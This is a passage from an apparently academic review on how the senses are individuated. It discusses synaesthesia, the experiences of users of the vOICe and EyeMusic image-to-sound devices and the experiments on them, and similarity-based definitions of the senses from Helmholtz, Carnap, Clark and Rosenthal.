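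Even activity in the colour area would be hard to interpret, because imagining a colour activates that area in everyone. *The role of conceptual knowledge in understanding synaesthesia* cites a study in which 38 synaesthetes reported more vivid visual imagery than other people, so some of the positive results may come from imagination.

Hupé and Dojat suggest that synaesthesia may be a special kind of childhood memory. On this view, "Wednesday" brings yellow to mind somewhat as "lemon" does for most people, except that the synaesthete cannot prevent it. A sound would still lead to an experience of colour, but through ordinary recall rather than rerouting, so coloured hearing would provide no more evidence about cortical dominance than picturing a lemon does.

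The theory that synaesthetes have extra connections is also in doubt, since Hupé and Dojat found no strong evidence that synaesthetes' brains are structurally different. More recently, *Increased left fusiform surface area* (Lahbari, Delsanti and colleagues, 2026) reported a difference on the underside of the brain in people who see speech as written words. Hupé and Dojat do not count this experience as synaesthesia, because the link between a spoken word and its spelling isn't arbitrary.

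### The "dangling" explanation

Hurley and Noë try to reconcile these cases with their sensorimotor hypothesis by suggesting that the new input "dangles", meaning that the person's movements hardly affect it and it isn't connected with what the other senses are detecting. In the phantom-limb experiments, for instance, the experimenter strokes the amputee's face while the amputee sits still. Hurley and Noë propose having amputees stroke their own faces while watching in a mirror, so that what they do, see and feel changes together. If the hypothesis is right, the hand's area should then defer, and the amputees should no longer feel the touch in the phantom.

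They cite Ramachandran's work with a mirror box as support. One patient's phantom hand had been stuck in a painful position for ten years. The box made a reflection of his intact hand appear where the phantom seemed to be. When he tried to move both hands, he saw the reflection move, felt the phantom move, and had less pain. This shows that seeing a movement can change how a phantom feels. But the patient still felt a hand, so the case doesn't show that any brain area had taken on a new expression.

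Amoruso and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of amputees who feel tingling in the phantom hand while shaving. Shaving is a rough version of the proposed test, because people stroke their own faces, usually in front of a mirror, and many do it every day. If the feeling persists through months of this, the prediction is wrong. Anecdotes are weak evidence, though, and a proper experiment would need Amoruso's controls for expectation and evidence that signals from the face reach the hand's area. Without that evidence, the feeling could disappear because the person was attending to their face, even if no area had deferred.

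Synaesthesia is harder for the hypothesis to explain, and Hurley and Noë admit that they have no worked-out account of it. They offer one clue, from an experiment in which synaesthetes named the colour of a patch more slowly if they had just seen a letter whose synaesthetic colour was different. The effect vanished when the letter appeared too briefly for them to notice it, although an unnoticed letter still influenced how quickly they named another letter. Hurley and Noë take this as a hint that synaesthetic colours lack some of the connections of ordinary ones. But perhaps the colour appears only once the person has recognised the letter. The missing connection would then be between an unnoticed letter and its colour, and the result would not show whether the colour is connected to movement.

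Coloured hearing doesn't obviously dangle either, because people can usually produce the sound themselves. A child for whom "Wednesday" is yellow can presumably bring on the yellow by saying the word, and has years to learn the connection. By Hurley and Noë's own conditions, this seems to give the colour area an opportunity to defer. They could reply that speaking only switches the colour on, whereas a seen colour also changes as the eyes move and the light shifts. They allow for degrees of dangling, but don't specify how much connection to movement deference requires.

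Without such a standard, the explanation risks being circular, because any case of dominance could be attributed to dangling after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to measure how strongly an input depends on movement before asking what the experience is like. For example, they could play words to a synaesthete through headphones and choose each word according to which way the person was facing, so that turning the head produced a consistent sequence of colours. If weeks of practice made the colours fade or become more like sounds, that would strongly support the hypothesis. If the colours stayed as vivid as before, dangling could no longer explain why they persist.

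## Hearing images: what users of image-to-sound devices report

The vOICe, which the engineer Peter Meijer described in 1992, turns a camera's picture into sound. The capitals in its name stand for "Oh, I see". Unlike the colours in coloured hearing, the sounds depend on what is in front of the user's camera. Some blind people who have used the device for years say that it lets them see.

### From picture to sound

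The vOICe scans each picture from left to right, typically in one second. A point's height in the picture sets the pitch of its sound, its distance from the left edge sets when the sound plays, and its brightness sets the loudness, with black areas silent.

In *Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device*, Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray (2021) used a version that covers pitches from 500 to 5,000 hertz. Equal steps up the picture multiply the frequency by equal amounts. A point at height *h*, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, has a frequency of 500 × 10^*h* hertz. Suppose the picture is a white line on a black background, rising from the bottom left corner to the top right.

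| Time since the scan began | Height of the line | Pitch |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 seconds | 0 | 500 Hz |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.25 | 889 Hz |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.5 | 1,581 Hz |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.75 | 2,812 Hz |
| 1 second | 1 | 5,000 Hz |

The listener hears a single tone glide upwards for one second. A grey line makes the same glide more quietly, and a falling line makes a downward one. A large X produces both glides at once, and they cross halfway through.

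A horizontal line becomes a steady tone that lasts the whole second, while a vertical line becomes a short burst of many pitches played together. The two lines look the same except for their orientation, but they sound very different. The code keeps all the information about where the points are but changes which pictures seem alike. It also takes a second to present what a sighted person takes in at once.

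The EyeMusic, a later device, scans pictures in a similar way but also codes some colours.

### Two experienced users

In 2010 the psychologist Jamie Ward and Meijer described two long-term users of the vOICe, whom they called PF and CC. PF had gone blind at 21 and CC at 33. Both said that they had developed detailed visual experience within months of heavy use, and that it had kept changing for years.

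In *Beyond vision*, Deroy and Auvray quote PF's account of looking down into the sink after washing the dishes, to check that the water had drained, and realising that she could see depth. She also reported seeing colours, although the vOICe conveys only brightness. She said her mind coloured in things such as grass, tree bark and leaves, while an unfamiliar sweater would look greyish black. CC reported no colours. Jean-Rémy Martin and François Le Corre argue in *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* that PF may simply have been inferring or imagining the colours of familiar things.

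This is very plausible for the colours, but PF also reported seeing light, and the device does convey brightness. Meijer (2013) reproduces a message in which she says that the vOICe gives her true light perception, like a black-and-white television. She also says that without the device she sees a grey fog through a small slit in her left eye. PF can therefore compare the light she gets from the vOICe with real light, which makes her a better judge of whether it is visual. However, her visual system still gets some signals from an eye, so she is a less clear example of visual experience produced by sound alone.

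Both users said that they saw sounds even without the device. Farina's *Neither Touch nor Vision* quotes a description that compares this to having two monitors, one showing a blurred grey version of the real world and the other a light arc on a plain grey background, with attention switching between them. PF said that her images did not vary with her mood or surroundings. Farina points out that both users were long-term collaborators of Meijer's, so they may not be typical.

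### A man with a retinal implant and the EyeMusic

*A case study in phenomenology of visual experience with retinal prosthesis* (Maimon, Yizhar and colleagues, 2022) describes a man, GB, who could compare two very different devices. He was born with poor sight, and a retinal disease left him totally blind at 44. Surgeons later gave him an Argus II, an implant that electrically stimulates the retina based on images from a camera. He then trained with the EyeMusic twice a week for about nine months.

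The implant gave GB flashes and a sense of where edges were. He could find the border of a painting but not make out its content, and the image disappeared if he stopped moving his head for two seconds. In a public lecture, he said he could "distinguish" things with the implant but would not say that he saw. He described the EyeMusic differently. He said he could not tell that a shirt was green without seeing a green shirt, and that when he recognised a banana, he *saw* a banana.

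This is the opposite of what we would expect if what made an experience visual were the source of the signals or the brain area they reach. The implant's signals start in the retina and follow the usual route to the visual cortex, while the EyeMusic's start in the ears. But GB may not have been using "see" for a particular kind of experience. He said the image of a thing "comes up in my mind", and that the EyeMusic had changed how he recalled visual memories. At other times he said he could *hear* the details of a person with it. When somebody said "yellow", he saw yellow at once, whereas purple, which the EyeMusic does not code, took longer. The spoken word isn't the device's sound for yellow, so the colour must have come from memory, and months of practice had presumably made him quicker to recall it.

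GB's flashes from the implant were probably visual experiences, but he could learn little from them about what he was facing. With the EyeMusic, he recognised the object from the sounds and then pictured it. If "seeing" means recognising a thing and having an image of it, he saw much better with the EyeMusic than with the implant, but this doesn't show that the sounds themselves had become visual.

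Maimon and colleagues also tested how well he could say where a person or an object was.

| Device | Correct answers | Expected by chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| EyeMusic | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32% |
| Implant | 14 of 28 (50%) | 28% |
| Both | 22 of 27 (81%) | 35% |

They conclude that combining the devices has an added benefit. The scores show no benefit over the EyeMusic alone, though the three conditions used different mixes of tasks. GB still found the combination useful in practice. He would use the implant to get somebody into the frame, then stop scanning and listen to the details. He did not want to take part in a controlled study, so the scores come from informal sessions at his home.

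### Pictures that interfere with sounds

Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues looked for a measure that did not depend on what people reported. They adapted the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in. If the word "red" is printed in blue, people are slower to say "blue", because they can't help reading the word.

Thirty-two sighted people learned to press one of four keys for each of four vOICe sounds, which corresponded to lines at four angles. In some trials a line also appeared on a screen, and they had to ignore it. Half the participants then trained with the vOICe for three hours over two days, matching sounds with pictures, pointing at a black circle while blindfolded and judging the angles of lines. The other half had no training. Everyone then repeated the task.

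Before training, accuracy did not depend on whether the line on the screen matched the sound. Afterwards, trained participants were right 92.7% of the time when it matched and 87.5% when it did not. They scored 92.0% with no line, so a mismatched line hindered them and a matching one did not help. The untrained group improved with practice but showed no such interference. Trained participants' mistakes did not follow the angle of the line on the screen, which suggests that they weren't just reporting the line they saw instead of the sound they heard.

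The evidence that training caused the interference is weaker than this makes it sound. A direct test of whether the change differed between the two groups fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07), and the interference appeared only in accuracy, not speed.

Even if the effect is real, it need not involve visual experience. Reading the word "red" does not give someone an experience of red, and a trained listener might work out "steep line, leaning left" without picturing anything. A different line on the screen would still interfere. Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues leave open whether the conflict arises in perception or in later thought, and whether in vision or in some format that the senses share.

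The trained participants also rated how much the experience resembled hearing, sight and sonar, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.8 for hearing, 3.5 for sight and 3.6 for sonar. The ratings depended on how well people could distinguish sounds by pitch, loudness and duration and pick out speech from noise. The half with better hearing rated the experience as much more visual when they were recognising shapes (4.8) than when they were locating an object (2.9), and as more like sonar when they were locating an object. The other half rated its resemblance to sight at 3.2 for recognising shapes and 2.4 for locating an object, a difference that was not significant. People with better hearing also performed better in training, but they did not show more interference.

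Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues suggest that good listeners pick out whatever information a task calls for, and that this changes the experience. But the difference between tasks is hard to interpret, because participants looked at four pictures on a screen during the shape task and wore a blindfold during the other two training tasks. Looking at pictures could easily have made the shape task seem more visual. The average rating for sight was already 3.4 before any training, just after the task with lines on the screen. Looking at pictures can't explain, however, why good listeners gave higher ratings than poor ones for the same shape task.

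An earlier study by Auvray and others suggests the same caution. Six sighted people trained blindfolded for about 15 hours. Some compared the experience with sight and some with hearing, touch, smell or sonar. One said it was visual when locating an object and auditory when recognising a shape, which is the reverse of the pattern reported later.

### Changing the code

If users come to experience shapes, does it matter which sounds represent them? Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility*, divided 60 sighted adults into three groups. One group learned the usual vOICe code. The second learned a code with the axes swapped, so that pitch indicated horizontal position and the scan ran from top to bottom. In this code, a horizontal line is a short burst and a vertical line is a steady tone. The third group heard an arbitrary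 tone for each picture.

On their first attempt at the learning task, the groups scored 90%, 84% and 72%. Kucinkas and colleagues then tested them on a mix of old and new pictures. Both groups with a systematic code identified new pictures at better than chance, but the third group did not. The group with the usual code scored about nine points higher overall than the group with the swapped code, but the difference was not significant.

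Some people find the usual code easier before any training. In *Auditory Sensory Substitution is Intuitive and Automatic with Texture Stimuli*, people who knew nothing about the vOICe matched its sounds to images at better than chance and did worse when the experimenters reversed the coding. Perhaps a natural association between high pitch and height gives beginners an advantage that mostly disappears after half an hour of training.

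Kucinkas and colleagues also asked whether participants could draw what they had heard. About 65% of the first group and 79% of the second said they could, compared with 29% of those who heard arbitrary tones. This gives structuralists some support, because the two systematic codes use pitch and time in opposite ways but both preserve the arrangement of points. However, the participants could already see, and the training encouraged them to use mental imagery. Only 12 of the 60 mentioned imagery when describing their strategies, while 19 described working out positions from the pitch, which sounds more like following a rule than seeing.

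### Sound in the visual cortex

Brain scans may not be a better way to find out whether sounds have become visual. In people blind from birth, recognising a human silhouette through the vOICe activates an area that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people, and recognising letters activates the visual word form area. But a 2026 review, *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, reports that even without a device, blind people who hear sounds associated with faces, tools or scenes show activity in much the same places as sighted people who look at them. The review adds that researchers still disagree about the mechanisms.

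*Pathways of Cross-Modal Access to the Visual Cortex in Late Blindness* reports that in people who went blind late, activity after a sound began in the auditory cortex at 38 milliseconds and in the primary visual cortex at 49 to 53 milliseconds. The signal probably travels by a direct connection between the two. The visual activity begins too soon for the listener to have decided to picture anything. Stiles also found, in a 2015 thesis, that device sounds activate visual areas when people listen passively or attend to something else. So if PF's images came from memory, they need not have taken any effort.

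But similar activity occurs in people who don't report seeing anything. In an earlier model based on brain scans, the auditory and visual cortex were connected in sighted as well as blind people, though more strongly in the blind. Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024), in *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, taught 12 blind and 14 sighted people to find objects by clicking and listening for echoes. After ten weeks, echoes produced more activity in the primary visual cortex in the two groups combined. Unless everyone who learns to echolocate starts to have visual experiences, activity in this area is not enough to make listening visual.

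### The comparison with reading

Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, think that using these devices resembles reading, whereas most others in the debate have assumed that it must be either a kind of seeing or a kind of hearing. Children who learn to read already know many words by ear, and letters give them a second route to those words, through the eyes. With practice they use this route automatically, but that doesn't make reading a kind of hearing, and calling it seeing shapes leaves out what makes it reading. On this view, a device gives its users a second route, through the ears, to objects they can already recognise in some other way.

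The comparison with reading explains why users need training, often with explicit instruction, and why they are slow. GB took 43 seconds to identify a banana. Deroy and Auvray also point out that nobody has shown that users can follow several objects at once, as sighted people can. They doubt that better technology would remove all such limits, because users would still have to learn a code. The interference experiment fits the comparison too, since the original Stroop effect depends on skilled reading.

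The comparison with reading fits PF's experience of the sink less well. A reader may picture a sink vividly, but leaning over doesn't change the page, whereas PF's soundscape changed when she looked down, and she learned something about the sink in front of her. The comparison therefore helps more to explain how users recognise things than how things come to seem present and at a certain distance. It also doesn't settle whether the experience is visual or auditory. Some people hear an inner voice when they read, and a user might similarly picture what the sounds describe.

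In *Beyond vision*, Deroy and Auvray go further and say that the skill should be classified separately from the senses, because it builds on them. One of their arguments is that we can't call the vOICe visual just because it responds to light and conveys distant shapes. Its designers chose those features, so they reflect what the device is for, not how people perceive with it. This is a good reason to be suspicious of classification by stimulus, but it doesn't establish what the experience is like.

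### Artificial synaesthesia

Farina accepts that Block and Prinz have good reasons to deny that users see, but objects that they conclude the experience is touch or hearing without considering a third possibility. Following Ward and Meijer, he suggests that long-term users acquire a kind of synaesthesia, in which a sound is both heard and seen. He lists five features of synaesthesia and thinks that device use has four of them: it is involuntary, memorable, consistent and spatially extended. Synaesthesia also tends to be emotional, which he says device use normally isn't. GB is an exception, since he called the EyeMusic "a powerful experience".

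PF and CC are the best evidence for this view, because they saw sounds without the device and PF's images were stable. The view also allows for the high hearing ratings that trained participants gave, since the sound remains on this view. But the description of two monitors, with attention moving from one to the other, sounds more like two experiences side by side than a blend. Farina admits that his evidence rests largely on two people.

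PF's images also differed importantly from ordinary synaesthesia because they followed a rule that covers new sounds too, and she could use them to learn about her surroundings. A synaesthete who sees "Wednesday" as yellow learns nothing about Wednesday from the colour. Calling PF's images synaesthetic also does not establish where they come from. Hupé and Dojat suggest that synaesthetic colours are themselves a special kind of memory. If so, Farina's account may be much the same as saying that users picture what they hear.

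### Only space

Martin and Le Corre take a third position, that what users experience is purely spatial. They argue that perceiving shape and distance together doesn't require sight. Ordinary hearing conveys little about shape and ordinary touch little about distance, but they think any sense could in principle convey both, and some fish perceive both using electric fields. When you see and hear your phone ringing on a table, they think, the experience of its distance is the same in both senses. On their view, trained users have this kind of experience without the colours or sounds that normally accompany it.

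Martin and Le Corre also reinterpret an experiment that others had taken as evidence of visual processing. In the Ponzo illusion, two horizontal lines of equal length lie across a pair of converging lines, and the upper one looks longer. Blindfolded sighted people who heard the figure through another image-to-sound device experienced the illusion, though less strongly than people who looked at it. Martin and Le Corre point out that people can also experience the illusion by touch, so the result does not show that the processing was visual.

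Martin and Le Corre can easily explain PF's colours, which they attribute to memory. Her experience of light is harder to explain on their view, because the greys she described corresponded to brightness in the scene, which is not a spatial property. Another difficulty is that GB and the trained participants continued to hear the sounds, though some users of other devices say they stop noticing the stimulation. Martin and Le Corre could answer that the light was imagined too, and that three hours of training is too little. A more basic difficulty is that people can notice a shape only if it differs from its background, in colour or brightness for sight and in pressure or texture for touch. It is hard to imagine experiencing a shape without any such quality, and Martin and Le Corre acknowledge that in ordinary perception the experience of distance is hard to isolate from the qualities that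 come with it.

### Users blind from birth

PF, CC and GB had all once been able to see, and the participants in the laboratory experiments with the vOICe were sighted. Memory or imagination can therefore explain nearly all the visual experiences they reported. Someone blind from birth has no memories of seeing, so any experience of light they had would have to come from the device or from the visual cortex itself.

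There is little sign of one so far. The blind people who saw flashes while training with a device that stimulates the skin fit this pattern. Martin and Le Corre report that all of them had some remaining sight or had gone blind late, and that none of the trainees blind from birth saw flashes. The flashes are therefore not a counterexample to the claim that the visual cortex defers to touch in people who have never seen. They suggest that it can keep producing visual experience once it has learned to.

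The Ponzo illusion also had no effect on nine people who were born blind or lost their sight before the age of two. Martin and Le Corre suggest that this was because the participants were unfamiliar with flat pictures of solid things, not because the illusion requires visual memory. Some said that the figure reminded them of a trestle holding up a table, so they had evidently made out the shape without taking it for lines receding into the distance.

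Prinz doubts that people who have never seen could recognise a visual experience, but researchers could instead ask them which things seem alike. A horizontal and a vertical bar have the same shape but make very different sounds through the vOICe. If trained users blind from birth judged the two bars to be nearly the same, and a burst of noise that didn't represent a bar to be quite different from both, their experience would be organised by shape rather than sound. The test would be stronger if it included people trained on each of Kucinkas's two opposite codes, who would have to agree about the shapes despite having learned to match them with different sounds.

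Even this result would not distinguish sight from touch, because people who have never seen know from handling things that a bar stays the same when it is turned. To separate the two senses, a device would have to convey something that touch doesn't, and the similarities among colours are the obvious candidate. The EyeMusic codes some colours but not purple, so a user blind from birth could not learn from it that purple looks more like blue than like yellow.

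## Defining a sense by similarity alone

Asking blind users of the vOICe which bars seem alike could reveal how their experience is organised, even if they couldn't say whether it was visual. Some philosophers and scientists define the senses by such comparisons. They propose that two experiences belong to the same sense if a series of small changes leads from one to the other, whichever organ or brain area is involved.

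### From red to blue, but not to sweet

Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist who had studied under Müller, proposed the idea in 1878. As Spence and Di Stefano report in *On sensory similarities*, he thought the differences between colour, temperature, taste and pitch were "so fundamental as to exclude any possible transition" from one to another. Red can turn gradually into blue through purple, but nothing lies between red and sweet. Helmholtz also denied that qualities of different senses could be more or less similar, so on his view it is meaningless to ask whether sweet is more like red or blue.

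The philosopher Rudolf Carnap took up the idea in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), usually called the *Aufbau* from its German title. He wanted to construct all scientific concepts from a single relation, the remembered similarity between one moment of experience and another. He first constructed individual qualities from this relation, then put two qualities in the same sense class if a chain of similar qualities connected them. He identified sight as the class with five dimensions, two for position in the visual field and three for colour.

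The philosopher Austen Clark later gave the idea a firmer basis in experimental psychology. In *A Theory of Sentience*, Clark (2000) explains how judgements of whether things match can put qualities in order. If someone can't distinguish shade *x* from shade *y*, or *y* from *z*, but can distinguish *x* from *z*, then *y* belongs between *x* and *z*. Ross drew on Clark's earlier work to argue that such steps connect red with other colours but not with C-sharp.

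### Sorting three lights and three tones

Rosenthal wants to sort the senses without relying on what people say about their own experiences, which he considers unreliable. He described his method in a chapter of the 2015 collection *Phenomenal Qualities* and restated it in 2025. It requires only that people try to tell physical stimuli apart. The aim is to find pairs that are just noticeably different, meaning that people could not distinguish them if they were physically any closer. People's answers vary from trial to trial, so researchers set a threshold, such as noticing the difference half the time.

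Rosenthal argues that stimuli for different senses are never just noticeably different, because people could distinguish them however close they were. It is unclear what would make a light physically closer to a tone, but a vibration of 220 hertz can be both heard and felt. In one experiment that Spence and Di Stefano describe, 12 people matched vibrations on the skin with sounds of about the same frequency. Presumably none of them mistook hearing a vibration for feeling it, even when the frequencies nearly matched.

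The table illustrates the method with invented results for three orange lights, A, B and C, each slightly redder than the one before, and three tones, P, Q and R, each slightly higher than the one before.

| Pair | Can the person tell them apart? | Could they if the two were slightly closer? | Just noticeably different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | no | yes |
| B and C | yes | no | yes |
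| A and C | yes | yes | no |
| P and Q | yes | no | yes |
| Q and R | yes | no | yes |
| P and R | yes | yes | no |
| any light and any tone | yes | yes | no |

We can start a group with A and add every stimulus that is just noticeably different from a member, repeating until there is nothing to add. B joins because of A, and C because of B. No tone ever joins, so the tones form their own group. In general, *x* and *y* belong to the same group if some list of stimuli begins with *x* and ends with *y*, and each stimulus in it is just noticeably different from the next. The procedure needs a sample with no large gaps, because without B it would have put A and C in separate groups.

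Combined stimuli are a more serious problem for the rule. An experimenter could start with light A, add a barely audible tone, then make the tone louder and the light dimmer in tiny steps until only the tone remains. Each step is just noticeably different from the last, so the steps form a chain from a colour to a sound. This objection is an inference from the rule's wording, but if it is right, the rule counts sight and hearing as one sense.

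Rosenthal could exclude stimuli that affect two senses at once, but the experimenter would then have to identify those stimuli before sorting the senses. Allowing only pure tones and single wavelengths of light would avoid this circularity, but it would also exclude purple, which requires a mixture of wavelengths. Helmholtz could reply more easily that in the series from light to tone, one experience fades while another grows, whereas in the series from red to blue a single colour changes. This is plausible, but it relies on what the experiences are like, which Rosenthal wanted to leave out of the procedure.

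### Which group is sight?

Suppose someone solves this problem and the procedure sorts the lights from the tones. The experimenter then loses the labels and has only a record of which pairs were just noticeably different. The record shows two groups of three, each arranged in a row, but the experimenter cannot tell from it which group contains the lights. Macpherson distinguishes the question of whether something is one sense or several from the question of what kind of sense it is. Chains of small differences help to answer only the first question.

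The chains also don't match one person's groups with another's. Each link is a discrimination that a single person makes, and nobody can compare their own experience of red with someone else's. So we need something besides the chains to say that two people both have sight.

Carnap's addition, the number of dimensions, is purely relational. He compared this kind of description to a railway map without names, on which we can still identify a station by how many lines meet there. But this number depends on which stimuli the experimenter uses. Clark notes that three dimensions are enough for patches of colour in a laboratory, but glossy surfaces, shadows and mist require more. Someone who saw only black, white and grey would have one dimension of colour and two of place. By Carnap's definition this person would not have sight, which is hard to accept.

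Philosophers also disagree about whether place should count as a quality. Clark thinks it should not, because a tone could come from somewhere else and still sound the same. On that view, sight has three dimensions of quality rather than five. Rosenthal replies that this shows only that a tone's location is separate from its pitch, loudness and timbre. The location could still be a quality in its own right, and he recognises separate qualities of size, shape and location for each sense.

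Clark identifies qualities using much more of the pattern of similarities than its number of dimensions. He defines orange, roughly, as the colour that is halfway between red and yellow and resembles both more than it resembles turquoise. He would define red, yellow and turquoise in the same way, so all the definitions depend on each other. These cannot mention stimuli because the same stimulus looks different to different people. If we ask two people with normal colour vision to pick a green that is neither yellowish nor bluish, they may choose different samples, and each may reliably choose their own sample again.

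Clark compares finding the same colour in two people to finding the same bone in two skeletons. One person's femur differs in shape from another's, but we can identify each by its relations to the rest of the body. This suggests a way to match whole senses too. If only one of Sally's groups has much the same pattern as Otto's colours, that group is probably her sight.

So far the account is purely relational, but Clark thinks it is incomplete because we can know that colours vary in three dimensions without knowing which three. They could be hue, saturation and brightness, but other sets of axes would also fit the same colours. Clark looks to the nervous system for the answer, and thinks it probably compares red with green, yellow with blue, and white with black. In a review of Clark's earlier book *Sensory Qualities*, Thompson (1995) describes the same two stages, in which researchers first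 find the number of dimensions and then identify the neural processes behind them. These processes are not relations among qualities, so Clark goes beyond similarity at the second stage.

Thompson also objects that there may be no single map for the neural processes to explain. The appropriate dimensions for colours depend on how they appear, for instance on a surface or through an opening. This makes it harder to match people by their maps, since a difference between two maps might come from the test conditions rather than the people.

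Rosenthal names the groups by the physical properties that they allow people to discriminate. In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal describe the mental quality of a shade of red as the property of a mental state that enables someone to distinguish that shade from other colours. On this view, Otto's sight matches Sally's because both allow them to discriminate the colours of things. It doesn't matter much that they choose different samples of green, since nobody would conclude that one of them was hearing the samples. But this adds a relation between mental states and the physical world, so the account isn't purely relational in the structuralist's sense.

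Defining a sense by similarity also resembles Grice's first criterion, the properties perceived, and shape causes trouble for both. People can discriminate shapes by sight or touch. Matthen asks in *The Individuation of the Senses* why we count the perception of colour and of shape as parts of the same sense. Similarity can't be the reason, since no chain of small steps leads from red to square. The philosopher Brian Keeley made a similar point about red and movement from left to right, both of which people see. Ross replies that having its own range of qualities, as sight has colour, is only a necessary condition for being a separate sense, so a lack of connecting steps does not always mean there are two senses.

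Rosenthal holds that people sense shape only through boundaries between other qualities, such as colours in sight and pressures in touch. He can therefore group seen shapes with the colours they depend on. This answer is convincing, but dependence is a different relation from similarity, and Rosenthal needs dependence to group colours with seen shapes even before he names the sense they belong to.

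Ross proposes a test for classifying a new sense by its connection with a familiar one. His example is the pit viper, one of the infrared-sensing snakes that Macpherson also discusses. He would count the snake's infrared states as touch if a chain of small steps linked them to its sensations of temperature, and as sight if such a chain linked them to the black-and-white part of its colour range. No experiment has yet found either chain. The test works only if we already know which of the snake's states are about colour, and Ross relies partly on physiology and genetics to determine that.

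### Warmth, pressure and flavour

Most people regard touch as one sense, but no obvious chain of similar experiences leads from warmth to pressure. Applied strictly, the chain test would therefore divide touch, which may be acceptable. Macpherson mentions that Plato distinguished pressure, temperature and pain by how they feel, and that some modern scientists separate them because each has its own receptors in the skin. Ross is less willing to divide touch, because he thinks that temperature and hardness each have their own range of qualities but that this doesn't settle whether they belong to different senses.

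Stimuli that combine warmth and pressure could connect the two as parts of touch. An experimenter could press a warm object lightly against the skin, then cool it and press harder in tiny steps. But if this series shows that warmth and pressure belong to one sense, the series from light to tone should show the same for sight and hearing. A rule based only on small differences seems to give no reason to accept one series and reject the other.

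Matthew Fulkerson argues in *What counts as touch* that experiences of touch belong together because people feel their features as belonging to the same object. When people hold a warm cup, for example, they feel both warmth and hardness as features of the cup. This explains why warmth and pressure belong together without requiring them to be alike. Fulkerson excludes itches and tingles from touch because they do not combine in this way into features of something outside the body. However, people also take the colour and the ring of a bell to belong to one object, so Fulkerson has to distinguish the way features combine within touch from the way they combine across the senses.

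Flavour poses the opposite problem, because it seems to be one thing but depends on two organs. The sweetness of strawberry yoghurt comes from the tongue, and most of the strawberry flavour comes from vapour that reaches the nose from the back of the mouth. If an experimenter gradually reduced the sugar and increased the aroma, people would probably notice one flavour changing into another. The chains would then link taste and smell in one group, at least for food in the mouth.

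This result fits how people talk about tasting strawberries, but it doesn't show that flavour belongs to taste rather than smell. In the *Symposium on Louise Richardson's "Flavour, Taste and Smell"*, Richardson resists the idea that scientific findings simply overturn everyday judgements about which sense is involved. Matthen describes a "perceptual" way of dividing the senses, which associates each sense with activities for finding things out. This may support Richardson, because people find out about flavour by eating, so flavour could belong to taste even though the nose contributes to it.

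The boundary between taste and touch may not be sharp either. Matthen notes that the weak current from a nine-volt battery usually feels like a touch on the tongue but sometimes like a flavour. If small changes in the current led from one to the other, the chains would join touch to taste as well. The ends of a chain need not be alike, which answers the objection Müller's critic Bridges would have made, that a battery does not taste much like food.

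### People who rate a colour and a sound as similar

The psychologist Lawrence Marks disagrees with Helmholtz's claim that qualities of different senses cannot be more or less similar. To him, low notes on a bassoon or an organ resemble dark colours such as brown and black more than they resemble yellow or white.

In 1989 Marks asked eight people to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from nine pure tones and five white lights. The tones differed in frequency and intensity, and the lights in brightness. Some pairs contained two stimuli for the same sense, and others a light and a tone. Participants marked a line from "extremely dissimilar" to "extremely similar". When Marks converted the ratings into a map, lights and tones could share one dimension of brightness.

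In an earlier experiment by Webb (1976), participants compared 16 combinations, each pairing one of four colours with one of four kinds of chord. Their ratings suggested that they experienced each combination as a single impression, which varied from dark to light and from compact to spread out. This result is less relevant to Helmholtz's claim, because participants compared one combination with another and never a colour with a sound.

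Spence and Di Stefano doubt that ratings like those Marks collected reveal a real likeness between the experiences. People may instead compare the positions of the two stimuli on their own scales, matching a light near the bright end of the lights with a tone near the high end of the tones. Adding much brighter lights to the set would test this. If people then matched the original light with a lower tone, they must have been judging its position among the lights. However, relative position can't explain every such pairing, because people also match pink with sweetness, and tastes have no agreed order.

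If Marks is right, his results undermine Isaac's suggestion, made in defence of Müller, that two sensations belong to the same sense if a person can compare them. They also threaten Carnap's chains, because a bright light and a high tone might be similar enough to form a link. They threaten Rosenthal's chains less, because someone can rate a light and a tone as very similar without ever confusing them, and no small adjustment would make them hard to tell apart. The ratings count against Helmholtz's claim about comparison but not his claim about transitions.

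### The tactile camera as a kind of touch

The tactile camera seems to be an easy case for Rosenthal's rule, although applying the rule to it is an inference. A small change in the camera's picture produces a small change in the vibrations on the user's back. Someone could produce the same vibrations by holding buzzing objects against the skin, and the user might be unable to tell the difference. So a chain leads from the sensations the camera produces to ordinary touch. No chain seems to lead to sight, because a sighted user could always distinguish a buzzing patch on the back from a bright patch on a screen.

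Rosenthal's way of naming the senses could give a different answer. Users of the device can discriminate light places from dark ones several metres away, which people normally do by sight. If the property discriminated determines the sense, the experience might count as partly visual even though the chains link it to touch. Rosenthal could reply that the experience discriminates only vibrations, and that users work out the rest. But Hurley and Noë dispute this, so he would need a reason to say that the user perceives the vibration rather than the distant cup.

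Hurley and Noë could also object that the rule compares brief stimuli and leaves out how they change when the user moves the camera. Researchers could let sighted users explore a scene for a minute with the camera and then for a minute by sight, and ask how similar the two experiences were. Users could surely still tell them apart, but they might find exploring with the camera more like looking than like being touched. A rule based on just noticeable differences would not take that result into account.

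Macpherson avoids choosing between sight and touch by giving the tactile camera its own position in a space of possible senses. The dimensions of this space come from all four of Grice's criteria, so the device can be close to sight in some respects and to touch in others. This is a sensible way to classify the device, but its position depends partly on organs and stimuli, not only on similarities among experiences.

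Rosenthal's procedure would still group the device's patterns with touch even if they reproduced every similarity and difference among the colours as vibrations on the skin, because they would still be only small steps away from other vibrations. Clark's method of identifying qualities by their place in a pattern would instead suggest that the user was experiencing colours. Both methods use only relations among qualities, but they disagree here because Rosenthal's chains depend on which qualities are connected, while Clark's method depends on the shape of the whole pattern.

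## Could colours and sounds share one structure?

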